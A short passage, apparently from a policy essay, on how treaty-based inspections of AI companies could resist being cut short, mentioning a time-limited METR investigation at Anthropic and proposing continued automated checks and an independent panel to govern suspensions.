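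A company may not need a pretext to end an inspection, because it can decline to renew the agreement. METR's investigation at Anthropic was to last eight weeks unless both sides agreed to extend it. Under a treaty, the host should have to keep sending daily commitments during any suspension, and the automated checks should continue. Inspectors could also keep working on records unrelated to the suspected leak. The suspension should end on a fixed date unless a panel that the host doesn't control finds enough evidence to extend it.
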